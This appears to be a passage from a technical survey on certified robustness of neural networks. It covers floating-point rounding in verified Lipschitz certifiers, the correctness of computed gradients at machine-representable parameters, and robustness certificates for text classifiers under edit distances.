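Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool for proving that code meets its specification. The certifier uses Gram iteration, computes with exact fractions and rounds every square root up. These precautions barely reduced the number of images certified. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the verified code certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified code. Attacks showed that at most another 1.72% could be robust.

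The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Its proof also assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic, which no deployed network does.

### When the network's own rounding matters

Lipschitz certificates usually understate the true radius, but this slack does not always absorb rounding errors. Murray tested the verified certifier on its three original networks, for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each network he found inputs with false certificates, where float32 arithmetic gave a different decision within the certified radius. Those radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, too small to matter in practice. With the 16-bit format float16, they reached about 0.009.

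A search over ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates for these networks at the radii people use, from 0.141 to 0.3. Murray then considered an adversary who controls the weights. He added a million to every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel it, much as in the example with x above. In exact arithmetic, this hardly affects the scores and leaves the Lipschitz constant unchanged, but in float32 it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger.

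The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The verified certifier certified 9,549 images at a radius of 0.3, but for 24 of them Murray found another 8-bit image within that radius that the network classified differently. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. More certificates may be false, because the search can miss counterexamples. Rounding is a minor concern for float32 networks like the three original ones, but it matters for anyone who certifies a network from an untrusted source.

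### A certificate that allows for rounding

Murray's solution keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding errors separately. Let m be the computed margin at x, L the Lipschitz constant of the top class's lead, and ε the radius.

1. The exact margin at x is at least m − E₁, where E₁ bounds the rounding error at x.
2. At any x′ within ε of x, the exact margin is at least m − E₁ − Lε.
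3. The computed margin at x′ is at least m − E₁ − Lε − E₂, where E₂ bounds the rounding error at every input within ε of x.

If the last number is positive for every competing class, the decision can't change. For example, let L = 1, ε = 0.3 and E₁ = E₂ = 0.08. A margin of 0.5 gives 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.08 − 0.08 = 0.04, so it passes. A margin of 0.45 passes the ordinary check because it exceeds 0.3, but it fails this one because the result is −0.01.

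The method computes the error bounds layer by layer. A layer can amplify the error it receives by a factor slightly larger than its largest singular value, and it adds new rounding error proportional to the size of its inputs. For a sum of n products in float32, the relative error is at most about n/2²⁴, or 0.0002 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. In float16 the bound is n/2¹¹, or 1.5 for the same image, which is too large to be useful. The method also checks that no result exceeds the largest number the format can hold.

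The table gives certified robust accuracy on full test sets. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit floating point (float64) and replaced parts of the worst-case bounds with measurements from that run. HIGGS contains particle physics measurements, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters, here in 62 classes.

| Data | Radius | Ignoring the network's rounding | Allowing for float32 rounding | With float64 measurements |
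|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

CIFAR-10 has the largest loss in certified inputs, although its network has the same architecture as the EMNIST one. The rounding bound grows with the length of the input, while the margin that the ordinary check requires grows with the radius ε. A CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Widening the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 units also raised the loss on HIGGS from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, before any float64 measurements.

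The check takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. Murray also runs Gram iteration in float64 and adds a bound on its rounding error, which cuts the preparation time for CIFAR-10 from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds. With ERAN, an existing verifier that can account for rounding, the share of CIFAR-10 images verified and classified correctly falls much more, from 41.3% to 3.0%, even though Murray undercounted ERAN's float32 rounding and had it cover a smaller set of changes.

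In float64, the method keeps all its certificates after accounting for rounding. In float16, it certifies nothing, which is a serious limitation because many large networks run in 16-bit formats. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but not the Python program that applies it. The theory also assumes standard rounding and doesn't cover hardware that fuses several operations into one.

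### Are computed gradients correct at machine numbers?

Bolte and Pauwels proved that the gradients training software computes are correct almost everywhere, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume. But a computer can store only finitely many combinations of weights, and any finite collection also has zero volume, so the exceptions could include every one of these combinations.

Suppose a computer could store only −1, 0 and 1. For each of these numbers c, the expression max(0, x − c) − max(0, c − x) equals x − c. The average of the three expressions is x, so its slope is 1. But software that uses 0 as the slope of max(0, z) at z = 0 computes a slope of 0 for the expression with c = x and 1 for the other two, so it gives the average a slope of 2/3 at all three numbers. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park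 and Aiken, 2023) constructs such a function for any finite set of machine numbers, and the computed slope can be made wrong by any amount.

They prove that this can't happen in a network where every unit has its own bias, a constant that training can adjust separately. Wherever such a network is differentiable in its parameters, the software returns the true gradient. When a unit sits exactly at its kink, changing its bias alone moves it to either side. If the output still has a single slope with respect to that bias, the unit can't have any first-order effect on the output, so the chain rule multiplies the software's arbitrary value at the kink by zero.

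The network may still have real kinks, where no gradient exists. Lee and colleagues show that these occur at no more than a fraction n/|M| of all parameter settings, where n is the total number of kinks in the activation functions and |M| is the number of values each parameter can take. For a million ReLU units and 32-bit parameters, that is about 0.02%. With 16-bit parameters, the bound exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. Even at a real kink, the software returns a Clarke subgradient, as the convergence theorems for such losses require.

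The bound weights all parameter settings equally, but training doesn't reach them all equally often. For example, biases often start at exactly 0, and an all-black image then puts every first-layer ReLU unit at its kink. Many networks also have layers without a separate bias for each unit, such as convolutions, which usually share one bias across all positions in an image. In such networks, the software can return a wrong gradient even where a true one exists, although Lee and colleagues bound how often this happens. Their analysis restricts the parameters to machine numbers but treats the calculations as exact, so it doesn't cover rounding errors in the gradient.

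### Continuity for text

The usual way to compare two texts is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. Two different texts are at least 1 apart, so the only text within δ = 1/2 of a given text is that text itself. Every function of text, including a classifier's decision, therefore satisfies the definition of continuity. If the labels are coded as 0 and 1, every yes-or-no decision is also Lipschitz with constant 1. A robustness guarantee is useful only if it covers texts other than the original, and which texts it covers depends on the distance used.

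| Distance | Texts that count as close | What the guarantee covers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between embeddings | Those with similar word vectors | Every combination of the listed word swaps | No insertions or deletions |
| Number of edits | Those a few characters apart | Every text within k edits | An edit may change the correct label |
| Between internal representations | Those the network represents similarly | How often the loss differs by a large amount | No guarantee for a particular text |

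### Boxes around word vectors

A language network first converts each word or character into a list of numbers, its embedding. One could certify a ball around each embedding, but most points in the ball don't correspond to any word. Suppose "good" has the embedding (1.0, 0.2), "great" has (1.2, 0.1) and "fine" has (0.8, 0.3). A certified radius of 0.2 around "good" doesn't include either of the other words, because each is about 0.22 away.

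*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) describes how earlier methods use boxes instead. The smallest box around the three words runs from 0.8 to 1.2 in the first number and from 0.1 to 0.3 in the second. If the score is twice the first number minus the second, it lies between 1.3 and 2.3 everywhere in the box. This whole range is above a threshold of 1, so with that threshold the decision is the same for all three words. In a deeper network, these methods compute such a range for every unit, one layer at a time.

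This proves that no combination of the allowed swaps changes the decision, but the method requires short lists of synonyms. If any word could replace any other, the boxes would contain every sentence of the same length. The method can't handle insertions and deletions because they change the length.

### Certificates for a number of edits

Luo points out that the Levenshtein distance satisfies the axioms for a distance, so a score can have a Lipschitz constant with respect to it. If one edit changes the top class's lead (the margin) by at most G, the certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down. For example, with a margin of 2.6 and G = 1, the certified radius is two edits.

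Abad Rocamora and colleagues compute G by multiplying the constants of the layers. This requires a distance between the sequences of vectors inside the network, which can contain different numbers of vectors. They use the ERP distance, which pairs vectors in order and adds up the distances between paired vectors and the lengths of unpaired ones, using the pairing that gives the smallest total. For example, the sequences (3, 5) and (3, 1, 5) are 1 apart.

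The embedding layer's constant is the larger of the length of the longest character vector, which limits the effect of an insertion or deletion, and the greatest distance between two character vectors, which limits the effect of a replacement. A convolution combines a few neighbouring positions at a time, with one weight matrix for each position, and its constant is the sum of the norms of those matrices. During training, each layer's output is divided by its constant to keep G at most 1.

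On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the convolutional classifier was correct and certified for 38.80% of articles at one edit and 13.93% at two. The method was at least 10,000 times as fast as earlier ones, and the only one compared that could certify more than one edit. These figures are still low, since for most articles the method can't rule out that a single typo would change the predicted topic. Multiplying the layers' constants can overestimate G, so the classifier may be more robust than these figures indicate. The method doesn't cover transformers, whose attention layers lack a global Lipschitz constant under ordinary distances.

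### One edit can change the right answer

Replacing one letter turns "The treatment is now safe" into "The treatment is not safe" and reverses the meaning. A classifier that detects claims of safety should answer "yes" to the first sentence and "no" to the second. If it answers "yes" to the first with a certified radius of one edit, it must also answer "yes" to the second, which is wrong.

For images, changes within a small enough radius usually don't alter the correct class. For text, the smallest possible change is one edit, which can alter the correct class, so even a perfect classifier can't have a certified radius of one edit on every text.

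Whether the label should change also depends on the task. A classifier that identifies the language should answer "English" for both sentences. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, argue that no single distance between texts can therefore suit every task. They instead measure the distance between the network's internal representations, which are the numbers a hidden layer computes for each text. The two sentences can then be far apart in a network trained to detect claims of safety but close together in one trained to identify languages.

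### Knowledge continuity

Sun and colleagues divide the difference in loss between two examples by the distance between their representations. If two examples have losses of 0.1 and 2.1 and their representations are 0.5 apart, the ratio is 4. If the representations are 10 apart, the ratio is 0.2. A network is ε-knowledge continuous if the average of this ratio over pairs of examples from the data is below ε. A few pairs with very high ratios may have little effect on this average, whereas a Lipschitz constant has to cover the worst pair.

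The resulting guarantee limits how likely a random example is to have a loss far from those of a chosen set of reference examples when its representation lies within δ of theirs. If the reference examples make up a negligible share of the data, the probability that its loss differs from theirs by more than η on average is at most about εδ/η. For ε = 0.2, δ = 0.5 and η = 1, the bound is 10%.

Sun and colleagues say that the guarantee has to be probabilistic because large parts of the representation space correspond to no actual text. The guarantee applies to images as well as text, and it doesn't require attention to be Lipschitz. But it limits changes in the loss, not in the decision, and it doesn't specify how many edits can be made to a text before the decision changes. It also assumes that examples are drawn at random from the data, whereas an attacker can choose a rare text that has little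 effect on the average.
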